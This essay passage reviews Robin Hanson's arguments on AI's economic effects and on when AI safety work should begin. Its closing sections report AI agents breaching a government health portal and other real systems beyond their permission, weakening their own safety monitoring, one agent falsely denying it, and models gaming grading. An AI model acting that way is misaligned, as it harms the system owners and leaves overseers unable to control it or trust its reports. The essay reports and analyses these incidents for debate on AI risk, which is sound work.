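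Scholl and Hanson first asked what predicts how automated a job is. Pay, employment and two published measures of which jobs were vulnerable to automation together explained about 15% of the variation. The 25 best O*NET features explained about 55%, and adding the other measures explained little more. The strongest predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work, and another was how important it is to repeat the same tasks. These are features of old-fashioned mechanical automation. A revolution driven by deep learning should have made different features matter, but they found no such change over the 20 years.

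They also found no significant rise in the average level of automation. Jobs had become more suitable for automation, perhaps because employers had automated neighboring tasks, and this change predicted a rise in automation of about a third of a standard deviation. On average, pay and employment neither rose nor fell in jobs that became more automated. Hanson told Docker that he saw no sign of an automation revolution up to 2019, though one could still come. In *No Recent Automation Revolution*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he added in May 2025 that, according to Scholl, another five years of data did not change the results much.

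Hanson told Docker that he had looked at each job in each year, but 1,505 reports on 832 jobs is fewer than two per job over two decades. That is enough to compare jobs with each other, but not to show clearly how any one job changed. The experts' standards may also have changed. Hanson concedes in *Automation: So Far, Business As Usual*, also on Overcoming Bias, that if raters came to expect more of a "highly automated" job, automation could have increased greatly without raising the scores. This matters less for the finding about predictors, because a standard that rises equally for every job leaves the ranking of jobs unchanged.

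An average across all jobs can also hide opposite changes in different groups. In *The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets*, Aaronson and Phelan (2020) studied only low-wage work over the same two decades. They found that automation had accelerated since the financial crisis and spread to more kinds of jobs, reducing employment in routine mental and manual work, while demand rose for jobs that involve dealing with people. Hanson had allowed for effects in narrow categories, such as jobs that use robots, so both studies can be right.

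Todd found no large effect of AI on output or employment by late 2026, so the break Hanson was looking for has not appeared in those data either. But economy-wide totals can hide losses in particular occupations, as Hanson's average can.

### The billion-dollar bet

Hanson considered customer revenue his most direct measure. People were excited about GPT-3 and DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, so he asked whether anyone was paying to use them. He had bet Alex Tabarrok, a fellow economist at George Mason, that products like GPT-3 would earn less than $1 billion.

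Hanson was vague about the bet's deadline, telling Docker it was "the next 10 years, I guess". The forecasting site Metaculus ran a question on whether he would win, with a deadline of the end of 2024. That date is probably right, since Hanson mentioned a Metaculus question on the bet. By early 2025, Metaculus had closed the question to forecasts but had not formally resolved it. Hanson did not name the stakes on air, and it is unclear whether he has paid.

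Hanson clearly lost under either deadline. The prediction-market question *Will OpenAI reach $12B annualized revenue by end of 2025?* lists OpenAI's annualized revenue as $1 billion in August 2023, $2 billion in February 2024 and $3.4 billion that June. Even if sales had risen only on those dates, OpenAI would have taken in about $1.2 billion from August to June. Sales at the June pace would have added $1.7 billion by the end of the year. In November 2022, Hanson said that forecasters gave him roughly even odds. By the time the question about his bet closed, 360 forecasters put his chance of winning at 0.1%.

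Apart from the bet, he argued to Docker that $1 billion is tiny in the world economy, and that people who are unsure whether revenue will reach that level are not expecting a revolution. $1 billion was indeed only about 0.001% of world output, and it was fair to infer that the forecasters expected no revolution. But they were badly wrong about revenue, so their low expectations were poor evidence of what would happen.

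Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic has continued to climb. OpenAI's reached an annual pace of $10 billion in June 2025 (Paoli, 2025, *Mark Cuban says OpenAI 'earned every penny'*). Anthropic's rose from $1 billion in December 2024 to $3 billion in May 2025, and was above $47 billion by May 2026. Adding OpenAI's $24 billion gives about $71 billion, though this sum is rough because the two companies may count sales through cloud providers differently. It is about 0.06% of world output, so Hanson could still fairly call it small.

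The growth rate is harder for Hanson to dismiss. Anthropic's sales pace doubled roughly every three months between December 2024 and May 2026. At that rate, it would match the income of all the world's workers in about three years. Nobody should expect this, and Anthropic apparently doesn't. Peterson cites a Reuters report that the company forecasts revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, which implies doubling about once a year. Still, the example shows that AI's tiny share of the economy is weak reassurance, because how soon AI could matter also depends on how fast it grows.

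Customers also don't yet cover the full cost of what they use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI took in about $6 billion from August to December 2025 and spent about $4 billion of it on the computing needed to run its models, before its other costs. Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, though later reports show its earnings improving. Hanson asked whether people would pay for AI, and they do, but given these losses it is still unclear how many would pay a price that keeps the companies in business.

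### Insurance against losing every job

Hanson thinks people can prepare for a break in the trend without agreeing on how likely it is. In Overcoming Bias, he proposes insurance against robots taking most jobs. The first step is to define the event, for example as a fall in labor force participation from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years, before a fixed date. A fund then buys assets likely to hold their value whether or not the event happens, such as global stocks, bonds and real estate, and splits each share into two tickets. One ticket becomes the full share if the event happens, and the other if it doesn't.

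Suppose a share costs $1,000. Since exactly one of the tickets will pay out, their prices should add up to $1,000. Workers might buy the first ticket for $50, and investors the second for $950. If robots take most jobs by the date on the tickets, the workers get the share and can sell it to live on. If not, the investors get a $1,000 share that cost them $950, and workers buy new tickets with a later date.

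Unlike share prices, the ticket prices would also provide a forecast of this particular event. In the example, workers pay 5% of the share's price, which suggests a chance of about 5%. But if automation made stocks soar, the first ticket would be worth more than the probability alone implies, and its price would overstate the risk.

Hanson estimates that insuring a US median wage of $30,000 against a 1% annual risk would cost about $300 a year. That seems too low for most workers, because it covers only one year of lost wages, and someone who permanently loses their job would need many years' worth. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that an insured worker would still suffer if mass unemployment damaged society. Hanson replied that the damage would be smaller if more people had insurance. He also expects regulations to hinder sales of this insurance to workers, and says he hasn't yet persuaded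 anyone worried about AI to pursue the plan. A paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, recommends the more conventional step of piloting wage insurance, since policymakers can't yet tell whether AI will create more jobs than it destroys.

### A bet on growth

Newer bets avoid the main flaw of the GPT wager, which was that its threshold was too low for passing it to settle much. The writer Freddie deBoer has offered to bet that the economy will stay basically normal through February 2029. In a passage quoted in Kling's *AI and the Economy*, he says he uses unemployment, wages and GDP because vague terms like AGI let people change the criteria later. An earlier wager, described in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, is between the economist Bryan Caplan and Matthew Barnett. Barnett wins if world output in any year before 2043 exceeds its previous peak by 30%. They set the stakes in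 shares of a stock index because a few thousand dollars would mean little after growth like that.

The economist Benjamin Moll arranged a larger bet in August 2026. Under the terms posted on his website, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the yes side wins if US output per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15% in a year by the end of 2033. At that rate, incomes would double in five years. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on yes, and Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 on no. The terms compare each quarter with the highest level reached at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession can't win the bet. They also count only humans in the population.

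The four-to-one odds imply a 20% chance of explosive growth, but they are odds that five people agreed on, and each side presumably thinks they favor it. MacAskill's side would collect its winnings just after people had become much richer, when money would be worth less to them, so its members probably put the chance above 20%. Moll's side would win even if the United States grew by 8% a year, which would be astonishing.

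Tabarrok took the optimistic side against Hanson on revenue, but he sides with the skeptics on explosive AI-driven growth. Econlib (2013) credits him with the line that a bet is a tax on bullshit, and in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he writes that neither side is bullshitting and that he would side with Moll.

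## When to start working on AI safety

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hanson gives a reason besides a long timeline to put off work on AI safety. He argues that people can do little to prevent a problem until they have seen fairly concrete versions of the system that will cause it. He doesn't object to some people worrying about each thing that could go wrong with a future technology, but he questions how early this should start and how much effort should go into it compared with looking for benefits.

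### Car crashes, coups and brakes

Hanson treats misalignment as one example of losing control of a system, like a driver losing control of a car in a crash or a government losing control of its army in a coup.

To prevent crashes, engineers need a rough idea of how big and fast cars are, how sharply roads curve and how much the weather matters. To prevent a coup, a government needs to know what weapons the army has and what plotters would have to seize, such as television stations or roads. Someone in the year 1000 might have imagined tanks, airplanes or car accidents, but Hanson thinks it was too early to work on any of them. He says that before anyone had seen a car, nobody could have known that brakes were the right idea rather than big bubbles sticking out of the front. Early industrial engineers could have listed general safeguards, such as off switches and shields, but he doubts they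 could have done much more.

Engineers sometimes prevent accidents that have never happened. The designers of a nuclear plant go through every possible failure, and every pair of failures, and change the design to avoid the worst results. But Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that this works only with a design detailed enough to ask what happens if a particular pipe bursts.

In the 2023 podcast conversation *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania asked Hanson what AI safety researchers do. Hanson compared them to people in 1500 trying to prepare for modern war and industry. They could reason very abstractly, or they could practice on the most similar thing available, perhaps a windmill. Likewise, some safety researchers reason about an idealized agent, which he thought had led to limited progress. Others find and fix problems in current models, but he thought those problems were too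 small to reveal much about an AI that rapidly improves itself.

### What counts as a warning

Docker suggested that if AI is progressing fast, today's systems may already be close enough to the dangerous ones to be worth studying. Hanson replied that the speed of progress is an indirect measure. It can give an early warning, but a more direct sign should follow, and the most direct is an actual loss of control in a use where a lot could go wrong. He therefore considered a self-driving car more worrying than a self-operating toaster.

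Docker pointed out that small examples already existed. If designers tell an agent in a game to run as far as it can, it may run in circles, which satisfies the instruction but isn't what they wanted. Hanson compared this to computer security. Banks and armies put far more effort into security than video game makers do because they have more to lose, so a failure in a game is poor evidence of a problem in banking. He said that leaving his backpack unlocked doesn't mean someone will break into his house and murder him. His front door lock would stop an ordinary burglar but not a military-grade professional, and he would consider a better one if people were breaking into nearby houses and killing the residents.

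This analogy fits some failures better than others. A backpack has no lock because its owner decided it didn't need one. The designers of the running agent wanted it to run far but failed to specify that correctly. If companies train important systems with the same methods, those systems could have the same flaw, however much the companies care about the result.

### Planning, saving and the costs of worry

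Docker feared that by the time Hanson's kind of evidence appeared, it might be very late. Hanson granted that if nobody had invented locks, he might want somebody working on the idea. But he thinks groups generally plan too much. Projects costing more than a billion dollars typically finish late and over budget, and don't work very well. He also cited physicist Freeman Dyson's book *Infinite in All Directions* for the lesson that innovation goes better by trial and error. Attempts to design a huge fusion reactor from scratch took decades and failed.

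These examples are evidence against rigid plans more than against preparation. Trial and error also works only if people can survive and correct their errors, as Hanson explained to Hanania. If a new housekeeper misunderstands an instruction, you can explain it again. But if you had to write down every instruction in advance and could never correct a mistake, you would have to foresee everything. A very fast takeoff would put humanity in that position, so his advice to wait depends on change being slow enough for people to react.

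Docker then argued that the world was spending so little on AI safety that the spending was a cheap hedge. Hanson proposed putting money into a fund now and spending it once there was something concrete to study. He makes the same suggestion in his June 2022 Overcoming Bias essay, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* The benefit depends on how long the wait is. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, $1 million grows to about $131 million in a century, but to only $1.2 million in four years. Waiting also loses years that researchers would have spent learning, which the fund can't replace.

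He was more concerned about the other effects of fearing AI than about money. He told Docker that this fear encourages regulation, drains enthusiasm for new technology and draws people away from other questions about the future. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that the number of people working on AI risk should never be zero, since somebody has to keep asking whether the time has come, and that even 100 researchers might be fine. He objected that tens or hundreds of thousands of other people who think about the future focus on AI risk, though they can't do much about it. He would divide attention among scenarios roughly by their probability, with some extra weight for those with extreme consequences.

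He also worried that the public could stop listening if it hears too many early alarms about AI. Similarly, enthusiasts have said for 50 years that the time for space colonization is now, so people may not listen when it finally is.

So far there is little sign that fear has reduced enthusiasm for AI. People worried about AI safety founded Anthropic, which is now one of the companies leading the boom. The effect on other subjects is harder to measure, and Hanson may be right that they have lost out.

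### Reasons not to wait

Hanson told AI Impacts that the argument for starting work on AI safety early is perfectly plausible given a fast takeoff of the kind Yudkowsky describes, though Hanson considers that scenario unlikely. In that scenario, people could act only beforehand, and since they wouldn't know when the takeoff was coming, they would have to start now. In 2022 Hanson was puzzled that many experts on AI risk rejected such extreme scenarios but still thought the work was urgent.

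One possible reason to start early is that research takes years to mature. Asya Bergal, who interviewed Hanson for AI Impacts, reported that other people she had spoken to favored "field building". They argued that it is worth training more researchers now even if AI is far off, and that today's problems may overlap with later ones. Hanson replied that it would have been silly to build a field in the year 1000 to study nuclear war. He said people should build a field just before using it, and that starting ten times too early is crazy.

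That rule is sensible, but its result depends on the timeline. Suppose a field takes ten years to build. If human-level AI was at least a century away, as Hanson estimated, starting in 2019 was at least ten times too early. But the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050, which is only 24 years away, or about 2.4 times as long as the field would take to build. On that timeline, Hanson's rule gives much less reason to wait.

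Another answer is that a clear warning may never come. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux worries that people could gradually hand their decisions to machines without a dramatic moment of losing control. In *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan*, Cotra considers faster discovery inside AI companies a better signal than benchmark scores, but outsiders may not see it in time. She wants companies to report regularly on their models' abilities and on their most worrying incidents, such as models lying and covering up logs.

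People may also ignore the warnings they receive. Hanson told AI Impacts that computer security experts are roughly right about the dangers, but that most firms ignore them because they have more immediate business concerns. He chose computer security as his closest analogy for AI safety, so this is a serious difficulty for a plan that relies on people reacting once they see a problem.

Hanson is also calm because he thinks competition limits the harm any one system can do. On Overcoming Bias, he gives the example of an AI that schedules cars for a taxi firm. If the cars stopped picking up passengers, the firm would notice and replace the AI. An AI that ran a whole army could do more damage before anyone cut off its supplies, but other armies would oppose it, and governments already know how to guard against coups. Where a loss of control could hurt bystanders, as with cars and planes, he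 would rely on liability insurance. Yudkowsky replies that advanced AIs would cooperate with each other, so competition would no longer protect humans. Hanson finds this quite implausible.

### Less than 1%

Hanania asked how likely it was that Yudkowsky was completely right and that everyone would die in the near future. Hanson said it was "less than 1%". When asked whether it was also below 0.1%, he didn't give a number. He said he was even more confident that, if there was a big problem, it was too early to work on it.

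Hanson's figure covers only a sudden takeoff that happens soon, so it isn't directly comparable with broader estimates. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. Harford jokes that people make such numbers up. Even a low estimate would not settle what to do, since a 0.5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 40 million expected deaths. Hanson's case for waiting therefore rests more on his claim that early work achieves little than on his estimate of the danger.

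He also doesn't expect humans to stay in charge forever. He told Hanania that competition would favor descendants whose values differ from ours, and that these descendants would probably be artificial and made in factories. He doesn't think purely human descendants would keep our values either, which have already changed enormously. Overcoming Bias' *AI is Acceleration*, apparently from February 2026, argues that most worries about AI are really worries about the future, which AI may bring sooner. Descendants have always changed their values and eventually become able to win most conflicts with their ancestors, and Hanson expects AIs to do the same.

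This argument fairly challenges anyone who assumes that a future without AI would preserve today's values, but it is less convincing as reassurance about AI. Older generations usually live out their lives while values change around them. If AI compresses centuries of change into a decade, people alive today will be involved in the conflicts that Hanson expects them to lose.

Hanson recommends relying on law to live alongside beings with different values. He told Hanania that someone retiring to a foreign country should care more about whether people there obey the law than about whether they share the retiree's values. He would likewise want AIs that respect property rights and follow rules.

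### The incidents of 2026

When Hanson spoke to Docker, most examples of misaligned AI came from games and laboratories. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In June one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

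On 20 October, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company still judged the models' behavior misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

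People disagree about what such incidents mean. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu, who thinks current models obviously do things misaligned with human objectives. But he thinks AI companies may be building "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence, which would call for different policies. *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026) is an interview with a skeptic whose mind the incidents did not change.

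### Does 2026 meet Hanson's test?

In *AI is Acceleration*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that recent events haven't taught us much more about the social impact of future AI. He wrote the essay before the incidents, so we can only infer what he would make of them from the test he set in 2022.

These incidents seem to meet Hanson's condition for starting work on AI safety. AI systems got out of their makers' control and entered a government health portal and other real systems. In Hanson's front-door analogy, there have now been break-ins in the neighborhood, though nobody has died. The agents also fell short of his standard for AIs with different values, because they didn't respect other people's property when they entered their systems without permission.

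Hanson could reply that this is how he expected problems to appear. The known damage was small, engineers can learn from small crashes before there are large ones, and liability insurance could cover the victims. This is reasonable, but insurance pays only if victims find out what happened, and Australia took months to find out. Hanson also told Hanania he doubted that an AI could secretly plan a takeover, because organizations monitor and test their software. OpenAI's agents weakened some of that monitoring. They apparently weren't planning a takeover, and OpenAI did catch them, but it is risky to assume that monitoring will always work.

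By Hanson's standard, it is time to work on controlling AI agents that can act on real computer networks. It is less clear whether it is also time to prepare for AI that could overpower everyone. In 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts that it might be worth setting up a system to track progress, so that people would know when to start.

METR does some of this tracking. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that its own methods would detect a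 higher risk. This partly supports Hanson, since current models probably can't cause a catastrophe. But capabilities are improving quickly, so their current limits can't be relied on for long.

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). The worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Hanson had argued with Christiano in 2019 about whether smarter AI agents would be harder to control. Hanson said that economists studying how people control those who work for them had not found that intelligence makes the problem worse. If Christiano is right, there is almost no time left for Hanson's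 plan to save money and spend it later. Christiano's forecast is one expert's judgment, though, and is far more pessimistic than METR's assessment of the models that existed in July.

Work on real models gives some support to Hanson's point about concreteness. Anthropic found that its models discounted evidence that they had left a simulation. Researchers probably couldn't have studied that failure before there were capable agents to test in simulations. The finding also suggests specific remedies, such as checking a test's network connections and training models to stop when they are unsure whether a target is real.

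But early work on toy systems has also proved useful. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two short clips looked better. Little was at stake and no chatbot like ChatGPT existed yet, but OpenAI later used the same basic technique to train ChatGPT. Docker's agent that ran in circles was also more informative than Hanson allowed. It scored well without doing what its designers wanted, and Christiano now worries about the same failure in far more capable models.
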